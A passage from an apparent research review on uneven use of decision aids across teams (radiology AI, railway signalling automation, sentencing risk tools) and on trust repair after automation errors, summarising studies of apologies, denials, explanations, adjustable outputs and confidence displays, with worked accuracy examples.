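The departments had different tools and tasks, so the difference in how they worked isn't fragmented practice in the strict sense. The breast specialists may have been right to ignore a tool that marked so much harmless tissue, but the researchers couldn't tell because they had no full record of what later happened to the patients.

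### Four railway control centres

A study of British railway signallers offers a closer comparison because they all used the same automation. The system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train should go first. Signallers can switch it off, block it on one stretch of track or set a route before it does.

*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) studied four control centres where staff reportedly used the system to different degrees. The researchers picked two workstations in each centre and matched them as closely as they could with those in the other centres. They watched 21 signallers for 90 minutes each, and three of them a second time. All had used the system for at least five years. Each figure in the table is an average of three observations. Quiet time is time spent on anything other than signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper.

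| Centre | Reported use of the automation | Intervening, workstation A | Intervening, workstation B | Quiet time, workstation A | Quiet time, workstation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 9% | 12% | 27% | 10% |
| 2 | High | 4% | 13% | 45% | 21% |
| 3 | Variable | 11% | 8% | 20% | 29% |
| 4 | Variable | 6% | 10% | 14% | 13% |

These figures only partly match the centres' reputations. Signallers in Centre 2 had more quiet time than those in Centre 1 at both workstations, but intervened less at workstation A only. Three observations are too few to give a reliable average.

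Individual signallers differed more than centres did. Time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, and one signaller chose not to use the automation at all. One signaller whom the researchers watched twice at the same workstation intervened far more on one day than on the other, although trains were reportedly running smoothly both times. A manager who observes a single shift could therefore mistake one day's behaviour for a habit.

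Signallers who intervened least said they trusted the system more and understood it better. Balfe and colleagues compared answers to 19 statements with three kinds of behaviour, making 57 comparisons. Nine were significant, compared with about three expected by chance, so the general pattern is probably real, though any single result could be a fluke. It is also unclear whether trust and understanding led signallers to intervene less or resulted from it, because a signaller who leaves the system alone has more opportunity to learn how it behaves.

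### Courts, police and newsrooms

Many judges are free to ignore a decision aid. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five Pennsylvania counties about a tool that the state introduced in 2020. The tool adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions to estimate the risk that a person will reoffend. If the estimate is low or high, the judge's sentencing form suggests seeking "additional information", which usually means ordering a report on the defendant.

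Counties differed widely in how often judges ordered these reports, and the state hoped the tool would reduce these differences. But only two of the 15 judges regularly looked at its suggestions, and neither could remember the tool affecting a decision. The state's sentencing commission also found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

This came from judges' settled habits, such as ordering a report after every trial or almost never, and from the reports' limited content, not from an error by the tool. In the two largest counties, the reports contained information that judges could get by talking to the defendant. The commission had also removed the risk score from the form after public criticism, which left judges with little to use. Some had barely heard of the tool, and one, who didn't believe their county was using it, phoned a supervisor during the interview.

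Only 17% of the judges whom Pruss approached agreed to take part. They were probably more interested in such tools than other judges, so use among judges overall may be even lower than among the participants. About half of the participants worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025) describes a similar tension between algorithmic prediction and individualised justice in its account of the same tool.

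Other courts have used risk scores more selectively. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to deal with competing pressures. Robson (2024), in *Risk Roulette*, argues that research on judges' attitudes overlooks the laws and procedures that determine how judges can act on a score. Two judges with the same opinion of a tool may therefore use it differently if their courts have different rules.

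Teams also differ in how much pressure they face to use a system. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) compares a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. In both, people resisted predictive software by dragging their feet or obscuring the data it relied on, because they feared it would devalue their experience and help managers watch them. But police officers were under more direct pressure to use it, while legal professionals could ignore it without consequences.

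In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Christin uses the term "decoupling" for the gap between what an algorithm is supposed to do and its actual effect. The research covered four courts and five newsrooms in the United States and France, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Managers wanted journalists to track how many people read their articles and had software for this installed on every computer, but some writers avoided it on principle.

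The newsrooms also differed from each other. According to the LSE USAPP blog's (2021) review of Christin's later book, journalists at one newsroom left the readership figures to editors and managers, while those at a French one saw them partly as a sign of how relevant their work was to the public. This is weaker evidence about decision aids, because a count of readers doesn't recommend a decision and can't be wrong in the way a diagnosis can.

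### Hidden use and hidden avoidance

Managers may not know that their teams work differently. At the teaching hospital, the radiologists in all three departments opened the AI results, so a usage log would have made the departments look similar. Only direct observation revealed that radiologists in two of the departments ignored most of the results they opened.

Operators can also hide their use of a system. Suppose a hospital suspends its aid after an error, and a radiologist who still finds the aid helpful gets a second opinion from an AI tool on her own phone. The suspension gives her a reason not to record this. If the tool then misleads her, the hospital will treat the error as hers alone, and nobody will investigate the tool. A ban can encourage this behaviour if it removes the help without reducing the workload.

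None of these field studies measured how common undisclosed use is. Such use is hard to observe because people who break a rule will probably hide what they do from researchers as well as managers. An anonymous survey is likely to reveal more than a log of the official system.

Undisclosed use also makes it harder to tell whether an aid works. Suppose eleven teams openly use an aid and are right in 90% of cases, while nine teams have officially gone back to manual work and are right in 80% when working manually. If three of those nine secretly use the aid and also reach 90%, the nine will average about 83%, and the aid will seem to add about seven percentage points instead of ten.

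### What uneven use costs

The best evidence of harm comes from similar cases that ended differently. Pruss cites research on a Kentucky tool for deciding whom to release before trial, which found that judges ignored the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so racial disparities grew. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. Neither problem would have been visible from the scores alone.

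Patients may also face a higher risk of a wrong reading if their team has stopped using a more accurate aid, and they probably won't know which teams still use it.

Errors at handover are plausible, but the field studies offer only hints of them. Suppose a night team always runs the aid, so its doctors take an unmarked scan to mean that the aid found nothing. If the day team has stopped running the aid, a night doctor who takes over one of its unmarked scans may think that the aid has cleared it. For a similar reason, a signaller who blocks the automation on one stretch of track would need to tell whoever takes over.

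An ambiguous display makes such misunderstandings more likely. The Pennsylvania form shows the same words for low-risk and high-risk defendants. One judge told Pruss that people who know the words come from a risk tool may take them as a sign that the defendant is dangerous.

Teams can also spend time on checks that change nothing. Lebovitz and colleagues found that the AI tools took up extra time in all three departments, even on simple cases. If a breast specialist takes 20 seconds to open and dismiss each result, she will spend about 33 minutes a day doing this for 100 patients. The work may double if the next team doesn't trust a reading made with the AI tool and repeats it from scratch.

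Responsibility becomes unclear when the official policy no longer describes what people do. A radiologist who ignores the aid because her whole department does may find after an error that the policy required her to consult it. A colleague who follows the aid can be blamed when it is wrong. Brayne and Christin argue that predictive software doesn't remove discretion but moves it to less visible parts of an organisation, where people are less accountable for it. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversees how judges in Kentucky use the risk scores.

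In a 2025 editorial described in Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025), Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar propose giving AI and radiologists clearly defined roles instead of blending their work. That would make it easier to see who was responsible for a reading, provided every team kept to the same division.

### When performance data mislead

Uneven use can also distort an organisation's figures on the aid's accuracy. Suppose two-thirds of scans are routine, and the aid reads 97% of those correctly but only 76% of the difficult ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A team that uses it only on routine scans will record 97%, and a team that saves it for difficult ones will record 76%. The teams may disagree about whether the aid is any good, although both have measured it correctly for the scans they chose.

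An aid's recorded accuracy can even improve because people have lost trust in it. If every team stops using the aid on difficult scans after a serious error, its recorded accuracy will rise from 90% to 97%. If the vendor supplied a software fix in the same month, managers may conclude that the fix worked.

Forecasts of a tool's benefits can also go wrong this way. Before Pennsylvania introduced its sentencing tool, outside auditors projected that counties would become more consistent if judges ordered reports at the rates the tool suggested. Pruss points out that such projections assumed judges would always use the tool. The auditors examined accuracy and fairness without consulting its intended users, so they could not predict that judges would ignore it.

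The Intercept reports that Kentucky's tool had a positive effect at first, but that more than half of that effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who studied the tool, said judges were returning to their earlier ways. An evaluation of only the first few months would have made the tool look much more useful than it turned out to be.

To find out whether a public failure has divided its teams, an organisation needs records from before the failure. If ten of 20 teams rarely use the aid afterwards, for example, eight of them may have rarely used it before. The records should also show which cases each team handled and whether the aid's advice changed any decisions.

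### When variation is useful

Some differences between teams are sensible. The railway signallers agreed that their automation performed well in normal conditions, but many thought it performed badly during disruption. Signallers at a centre with frequent disruption would therefore have good reason to intervene more often. In some Pennsylvania counties, judges already received a more detailed risk assessment and preferred it to the state's new tool.

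People can also correct for a tool's weaknesses. Pruss describes a study in which staff screening reports of child neglect adjusted for their algorithm's limitations and reduced the gap it would have produced between Black and white children. In Virginia, judges who departed from the risk tool spared some young people the longer sentences it would have led to.

Judges in Kentucky used the same kind of freedom and made racial disparities worse. Local judgement is easier to defend when a team can say which cases it treats differently and why, and when someone checks whether the results are better. A team that avoids an aid only because of bad luck in its first 30 cases has not adapted to local conditions.

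Mixed practice also preserves manual skill, because teams that regularly work by hand can take over when the organisation withdraws the aid. But those teams need not do all the manual work. At the teaching hospital, radiologists had to reach their own conclusion before opening the AI result, so even those who valued the tool kept practising without it.

Comparing teams that use the aid with teams that don't can also show whether it helps and whether it has developed a fault. Suppose ten teams use it and ten don't, and each team handles 30 cases. That gives 300 cases on each side, which would probably be enough to detect a difference between 90% and 80% accuracy. Detecting a difference between 90% and 87% would take nearly 1,800 cases on each side, and more if accuracy varied a lot between teams.

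This comparison is fair only if the two groups have similar skills and similar cases. Teams that chose manual work may be the most skilled or the most overconfident, so it is better to assign teams at random or have each team alternate between the two methods. If the aid raises accuracy from 80% to 90%, the teams without it will make about 30 extra errors in 300 cases, which is a strong reason not to run the comparison longer than necessary.

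## Apologies, explanations and promises after an error

When teams stop using a system that still works, their organisation may try to persuade them to use it again. The system could display an apology, or its owner could explain what went wrong and promise to fix it. Researchers call such attempts trust repair. Much of the evidence comes from studies of robots that work beside people, so it applies only loosely to a hospital's screening aid.

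### What each strategy is meant to change

*A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) describes four common strategies for repairing trust in human-robot interaction (HRI). An apology expresses remorse and at least implicitly admits guilt. An explanation gives the reason for the failure. A denial rejects blame and points to an outside cause. A promise states good intentions for the future.

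After an error, people may doubt a system's ability to do the job, its integrity (roughly, its honesty) or its benevolence (its good intentions towards them). The table shows roughly which doubt each strategy is meant to address. It includes a fifth strategy, visible correction, in which the system fixes its mistake in front of the user.

| Strategy | Example after a missed tumour | Belief it is meant to change |
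|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I missed this." | The system, or its owner, means well |
| Explanation | "Images from the new scanner were too dark." | The fault has a known cause and limited reach |
| Denial | "Someone uploaded the wrong scan." | The error is no evidence about the system's ability |
| Promise | "This won't happen again." | Future performance and intentions will be better |
| Visible correction | The aid withdraws its reading and marks the tumour | The system can notice and fix its own errors |

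These pairings are partly theoretical. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that researchers have not fully established how each strategy relates to each belief. Real messages also mix strategies. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. Two studies of "apologies" may therefore test quite different messages.

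An apology that only expresses regret gives an operator no reason to expect fewer errors. An explanation can give one if it shows that the cause was rare or has been removed. A promise gives such a reason only if the person making it can change the system.

### How much trust comes back

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues had 30 people do two building tasks with a four-legged robot. In one, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it went to a storage area to count bricks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

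In the fetching task, average trust was 76.5 after a success, 57.0 after a failure and 65.6 after the apology. The failure had cost 19.5 points and 8.6 of them came back, which the researchers count as 44% repair:

(65.6 − 57.0) / (76.5 − 57.0) = 8.6 / 19.5 ≈ 0.44

The figure for the counting task was 38%. Most of the recovery was in ratings of how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. That seems reasonable, because the participants had heard an apology but had not yet seen the robot succeed again.

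The apology may not account for the whole 44%, because some of the trust might have returned without it. Naderi and colleagues compared people's ratings with the same people's earlier ratings, not with those of a group that got no apology.

In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate and rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout. Halfway through, the robot refused to help for 30 seconds because it was getting someone else out of the building, which the players couldn't see. Half of the players read only "I'm busy", and the other half read the real reason.

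| Message during the refusal | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust at the end | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 51% |
| The real reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 98% |

Without a proper explanation, players regained about half of the lost trust as the robot resumed helping and the game went on. Players read the explanation during the refusal, but it did little to reduce the initial drop in trust and helped only later.

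With 19 people in each group, these figures are imprecise. On a longer questionnaire, completed before and after the game, trust fell by similar amounts in both groups (6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 with it). Players who learned that the robot was rescuing someone also had good reason to trust it again, whereas an aid that misses a tumour has usually just made a mistake.

The best overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert, which combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared each repair strategy with no repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Esterwood called the effect too small to be practically meaningful.

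A small average effect may explain why individual studies disagree. In their 2022 review, Esterwood and Robert counted one study in which explanations repaired trust and five in which they did not. But two of the studies in the review had only 18 and 39 participants, and studies of that size will often miss a small benefit. By contrast, *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* describes an experiment by Hamacher and colleagues in which people trusted an apologetic robot about as much as one that had not failed.

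### When the errors continue

The effect of an apology may depend on what the listener thinks a machine is. In Esterwood and Robert (2023), *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, 400 people checked ten boxes that a simulated warehouse robot picked for them. For four of the five groups, the robot picked the wrong box three times. After each error it apologised, promised to do better, denied the mistake or stayed silent, depending on the group.

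Apologies worked better for people who had rated the robot beforehand as more capable of feelings. Ratings of its ability to plan and pursue goals made no clear difference, even to how well promises worked. An apology from a screening aid may therefore do little to restore the trust of a radiologist who regards it as software.

Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, tested whether apologies, denials, explanations and promises still repair trust after a robot fails repeatedly. None of them fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises restored people's belief that the robot meant well, but not their belief in its ability or integrity. Denials were the least effective. The World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023) quotes Robert as saying that three failures may be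 the limit for fully recovering trust.

The number three comes from the experiment's design, so it shouldn't be taken as a general limit. In the warehouse study with 400 people, apologies and denials still helped after several errors among participants who thought the robot had feelings. It is also unclear whether full recovery would have been desirable, because a robot that has just failed for the third time doesn't deserve its original rating. People who think it means well but isn't very good at the job may be right about its ability.

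Promises are particularly risky when errors continue. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Karli and colleagues in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. But it also cites *Robot Broken Promise?*, by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues, which found that when a robot made a promise and then failed again, trust fell further than if it had said nothing after its earlier failure.

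A promise that an imperfect aid will make no more errors is likely to be broken soon. If an aid is right on 90% of scans, it has a 65% chance of making another error within the next ten. A hospital can keep a narrower promise, such as having a person read every image from the faulty scanner, even if the aid still makes mistakes on other images.

Tabatabaei and colleagues found that varied failures damaged people's opinion of a robot more than repeated ones. They had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm that failed on three of them. The arm froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Some people saw one of these failures three times, and others saw each of them once.

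That reaction is reasonable if a repeated failure has one cause that people can learn to work around, while varied failures suggest the whole system is poor. But the comparison leaves out the important case where a vendor announces that it has fixed a fault and the same fault returns. Users then learn that the repair didn't work and that they can't rely on the vendor's announcements.

### Showing the correction

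Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied how the robot reacted to its failures. In one version, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In another, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. In a third, it named the fault, apologised and corrected a misplaced or dropped piece itself. People rated both versions that acknowledged a problem above the one that didn't, especially after the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grip one.

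The third version combined an explanation, an apology and a correction, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of the correction alone. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite better evidence from Lane and colleagues, who found that robots restored more trust when they corrected their own mistakes without asking than when they waited for permission or did nothing. A correction can be more informative than an apology or explanation because the user can see whether it worked.

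However, correcting an error doesn't remove the evidence that it happened. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned their university courses with a human adviser's help. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course choice before either the adviser or an AI assistant caught it. Everyone ended up with a correct schedule.

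In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who had seen a human adviser make a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again, even though an AI had caught the mistake. They did not trust the AI more for catching it. A second system that catches the errors of a hospital's screening aid might likewise make readings safer without restoring trust in the aid, although the study tested reactions to a human's mistakes rather than a machine's.

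### Who takes the blame

Study results differ most on denial. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) asked people to deliver medicines in a simulated hospital, either by sending a robot or by steering it themselves. The robot succeeded on 75% of the deliveries it made alone. After each failure, participants saw one of four types of message. The researchers used the choices of 16 people over 60 deliveries each to estimate how often trust moved between a "high" and a "low" state.

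| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure with a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure with a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure with a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure with an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial was the most effective message for keeping trust, but it did not help to restore lost trust. One successful delivery was about twice as likely to restore trust as the best message. The differences between messages are uncertain because each figure is based on a few dozen failures at most. No group saw a failure without a message, so any of the messages might have been worse than none.

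Other experiments make denial look riskier. In *I don't believe you* (2019), 82 people played a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise. They were more likely to retaliate if it denied responsibility or if it presented the broken promise as a matter of honesty instead of competence. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. But *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denying a mistake, justifying it and promising to do better all worked.

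One likely reason for the disagreement is how clearly people could see who was at fault. Esterwood and Robert note in their review that a denial relies on doubt about the cause of the error, and most robot experiments leave little. A user who can't check the cause may accept a false denial and keep relying on a faulty system. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denial to hide a robot's real mistakes.

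When a system admits fault, people seem to want to know the cause. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between apologies shown in pairs. Some apologies were little more than "sorry", some explained the error, and some focused on regret and the harm done.

People generally preferred the apology that explained the chatbot's mistake. But when the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching to a woman because of a gender stereotype, they preferred the apology that acknowledged how she might feel. They had no clear preference when it invented a reference to a scientific article. These results don't show whether an apology affects people's trust in the chatbot or their use of it. The chatbot also corrected every mistake, and the person it misled was fictional.

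### Repair without improvement

The most important objection to trust repair is that it can raise trust in a system that has not improved. The classic evidence is in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), which reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and said whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer.

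At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

The explanation therefore prevented disuse of good aids but also encouraged over-reliance on bad ones. Suppose the radiologist is right on 80% of scans by herself, and an explanation persuades her to follow her aid every time, however accurate it is. If the aid is right on 90%, she will make 100 fewer errors per 1,000 scans than she would alone. If it is right on 70%, she will make 100 more.

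Explaining why a system fails doesn't tell people how often it fails. An aid that mistakes shadows for soldiers may do so on one slide in 100 or on one in three. People may still relax after an explanation because an error they understand seems less alarming than a mysterious one.

The scoring in the medicine-delivery experiment shows how costly repaired trust can be. Participants gained 50 points when the robot delivered successfully by itself, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 for steering it. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned an average of 12.5 points:

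0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5

Steering was therefore the better choice unless a participant cared more about saving effort than about points. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87% to be worth sending. The long explanations said that staff had cleaned its camera or were fixing a power setting, but its success rate stayed at 75%. Any message that restored participants' trust made them more likely to choose the lower-scoring option.

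Esterwood and Robert themselves warn, in the study with 400 people, that if a robot can't do a task any better, an effective trust repair will lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. They also ask whether it is deceptive to design a robot that seems to have feelings so that its apologies work. In *Robot*, a University of Michigan School of Information news release about the repeated-failure experiment, Esterwood advises that a robot should master a new task before it tries to win back trust.

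Despite this objection, there is a good argument for repairing trust. An operator who has switched off an aid that outperforms her won't see it succeed, so a message that persuades her to try it again will help her patients. If the message was misleading, she may still find that out from the aid's errors.

An explanation can also improve use without raising trust overall, if operators learn from it where the system fails. Suppose a fifth of the scans come from the new scanner, and the aid is right on 60% of those and 97.5% of the rest. A radiologist who always follows the aid will be right on 90% of scans. If she learns about the problem and reads the new scanner's images herself, getting 80% of them right, her overall accuracy will rise to 94% with no change to the aid.

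Most of these experiments measure whether trust rises after a message, so they can't distinguish a useful explanation from a persuasive one. A better test would give the same message to users of two systems, one that engineers had fixed and one they had not. A good repair strategy would help people tell the fixed system from the unfixed one.

### From laboratory robots to public failures

Participants in these experiments lost points in a game, waited 15 seconds for a frozen robot or rejected the wrong box, but nobody was hurt, and most finished within an hour. Esterwood and Robert's review cites evidence that explanations work less well after more severe failures, though only from a single study. An apology that restores 44% of the trust lost after an error with foam bricks could restore much less after a patient's death.

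In experiments, a robot apologises for its own error immediately, to the person affected. After a public failure, a company or hospital manager usually speaks days or weeks later, to operators who may have learned about the error from the news. The operators know the company wants to keep selling the system and that its lawyers may have advised it not to admit fault.

Some findings probably still apply. The soldier-detection task is much more like a radiologist's work than fetching bricks is, and its main result doesn't depend on a robot's face or voice. A plausible explanation from a vendor could well increase reliance on an aid whether or not the vendor has fixed the aid, but we can't tell from laboratory results how large the increase would be.

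There is little direct evidence about how company statements affect the use of decision aids. Research on corporate scandals suggests that a denial can sometimes restore more public trust than an apology, even when there is strong evidence of guilt. But unlike members of the public who read about a scandal, an operator has to work with the company's product afterwards and may soon find out whether the denial was true.

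Companies have used most of these strategies after the failures described earlier. Amazon and Palantir denied that their AI was at fault. Epic defended its sepsis model but also released a better version. None of these cases shows how the statements affected use, because nobody compared operators who had heard them with similar operators who had not.

Cruise's experience shows that a repair must address the reason trust was lost, since its software update could not resolve the regulator's complaint about honesty. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found a similar distinction in an experiment with human and robotic partners. Explaining an error restored people's belief in their partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but explaining a deliberate choice restored only their belief in the partner's ability.

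A hospital manager who has to explain why a diagnostic aid misread a scan is in an easier position than one who has to explain why the hospital bought the aid without testing it on local images. The second manager chose to do this, and staff may accept the reason but still doubt that the hospital puts patients first.

Companies can also offer compensation, which a screening aid can't. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that compensation was the most effective repair strategy after repeated failures. But a medical aid's errors harm patients, and it is usually the operators who need to regain trust in it. Paying a patient may be the right thing to do, but it gives the radiologist no evidence of how the aid will perform on the next scan.

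A hospital could test the effect of its own statements by sending an explanation to half of its teams, chosen at random, two weeks before the rest. If the teams that got it early used the aid more than the teams still waiting, the explanation probably caused the difference. The hospital would also need to check whether those teams made fewer errors. Safety warnings should go to everyone at once, so this test would suit only messages meant to reassure.

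## Matching use to what the system can do

Winning back an operator's trust is useful only if she then follows the aid when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. To see how much that could achieve, suppose the radiologist's aid is right on 90% of scans and she is right on 80%. Each scan has two possible readings, cancer or no cancer, and her errors are independent of the aid's. On average, 100 scans would divide like this:

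| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Radiologist wrong** | 18 | 2 |

She and the aid disagree on 26 scans, and her choice of whether to follow it matters only for those. If she never follows the aid, she gets 80 scans right, and if she always follows it, she gets 90. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would get 85 on average. If she could always tell which of them was right, she would get 98. She would still get the other two wrong, because she and the aid make the same mistake on them.

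The aid is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements (69%), so if she knows nothing else about a scan, she should follow it. Overruling it helps only if she is good at telling which scans it got wrong. For example, if she wrongly rejects the aid's reading on 20% of the scans that only the aid got right, she has to catch 45% of the errors that only the aid made to get back to 90.

It is optimistic to assume that the staff member and the aid make independent errors, because a blurred scan can mislead both. If both were wrong on eight of 100 scans instead of two, with each one's overall accuracy unchanged, even perfect choices between their answers would get only 92 scans right. A hospital should therefore find out how much their errors overlap before it spends much on teaching staff when to overrule the aid.

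### Measuring reliance

One measure of over-reliance is the share of the aid's wrong readings that the radiologist accepts, and one measure of under-reliance is the share of its correct readings that she rejects. Raees and Papangelis describe two newer measures, which count only cases where the person's first answer differed from the aid's. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the aid's answer when only the aid was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her own answer when only she was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both, along with accuracy across all initial disagreements.

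| Strategy | Correct scans | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the aid | 80 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Toss a coin | 85 | 60% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Always follow the aid | 90 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Choose perfectly | 98 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A radiologist who never looks at the aid still scores 20% for over-reliance, because she makes two of its ten mistakes on her own. The newer measures avoid this problem. But none of the four rates should replace accuracy. In this example, always following the aid scores very poorly on two of them, yet it is more accurate than every other strategy except choosing perfectly when to follow the aid.

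A trust questionnaire can't replace these measures. Suppose two radiologists each overrule the aid on eight of the 26 disagreements. One is right all eight times and gets 98 scans correct, while the other is wrong all eight times and gets 82. They may report the same level of trust, and the usage log will show the same number of overruled readings. Raees and Papangelis add that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

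To calculate the newer rates, researchers need to know what a person thought before seeing the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected this first answer. But committing to an answer first may make people more careful, so these studies may overstate how well people use advice in ordinary work. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, so their results may not apply to radiologists.

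### Letting people adjust the output

An operator who would reject a fixed aid may accept one she can correct. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to forecast how 20 high school students had scored on a maths test, in percentiles. Participants chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or for those of a statistical model, knowing that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20.

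The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its results, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. A change of two percentiles can do little to correct an average error of 17.5, so people seemed to want some say in the result rather than a lot.

In a third study, 818 people used the model for ten forecasts, learned how large their average error was, and then chose a method for ten more. Over 80% in every group still used the model in some way. The table shows the average error in the second round.

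| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, with unlimited changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

People chose their own method, so some of the differences may reflect who chose each one. Still, small changes did not make the forecasts noticeably better or worse than the model's, so the benefit came from people using the model, not from their changes to it.

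This worked because the model was better than the participants. If a software update made an aid worse than its operators, a tight limit on changes would force them to accept its mistakes. The method also suits numbers better than yes-or-no readings. A hospital could let radiologists adjust a risk score or correct the outline of a suspected tumour, but they could only accept or reject a yes-or-no finding of cancer. The errors in these studies were routine and cost participants a few cents, so the results don't show whether adjustable output would persuade people to use a system again after a patient was harmed.

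### Stating limits in advance

Operators who already know how a system can fail learn less from a failure of that kind, so their trust should fall less. German researchers tested this with 47 people in a driving simulator. Some drivers learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors, and they experienced a malfunction in a practice drive. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode. Midway through the main drive, the car malfunctioned for about half the participants.

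| Drivers who had the malfunction | Trust before it | Trust just after | Trust at the next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew little about limits | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Knew the limits in advance | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Drivers rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7, and it fell clearly only among those who knew little about the car's limits. Telling drivers about these limits did not noticeably lower their trust before the main drive, when ratings averaged 5.19 among those who knew the limits and 5.33 among those who didn't.

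The two groups had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested whether trust fell within each group, but not whether it fell more in one than in the other. They also can't separate the effect of the information from that of the practice malfunction. Trust recovered quickly in both groups, so the information prevented a brief dip in trust rather than lasting disuse.

A system can also warn people at the moment it fails. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people took four short drives in a simulated car that began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. On two of the drives, a message told them to brake. Trust averaged 4.66 after those drives and 3.90 after the two without a message. The share of people who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the experiment to 28% afterwards.

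Higher trust after a warned failure is reasonable, because a car that warns the driver of its failures is safer than one that doesn't. But the results come from questionnaires and don't show whether drivers took over sooner. A driver who gets used to warnings may also stop watching the road and miss a failure that comes without one.

A screening aid could use both methods. The vendor could state which scanners it has not tested, and the aid could display a notice whenever an image comes from one of them.

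### Showing how certain the system is

A confidence display gives the operator a confidence figure for each case, so in theory she can follow the aid when the figure is high and rely on herself when it is low. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from US census data whether each of 40 people earned over $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and a model's. The model was right on 75% of these cases and the participants on 65%.

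Some participants saw how often the model was right on similar people, such as "8 times out of 10". They switched to the model more often when that figure was above about 80%. Participants who saw no figure relied on the model about equally, regardless of how often it was right on similar people. The pattern held even when participants had to decide whether to hand over a case without seeing the model's prediction.

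The display improved trust calibration but not accuracy. Participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, because the cases that were hard for the model were hard for them too. When they trusted the model less on those cases, they had no better answer of their own. Each version of the experiment had only nine people, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

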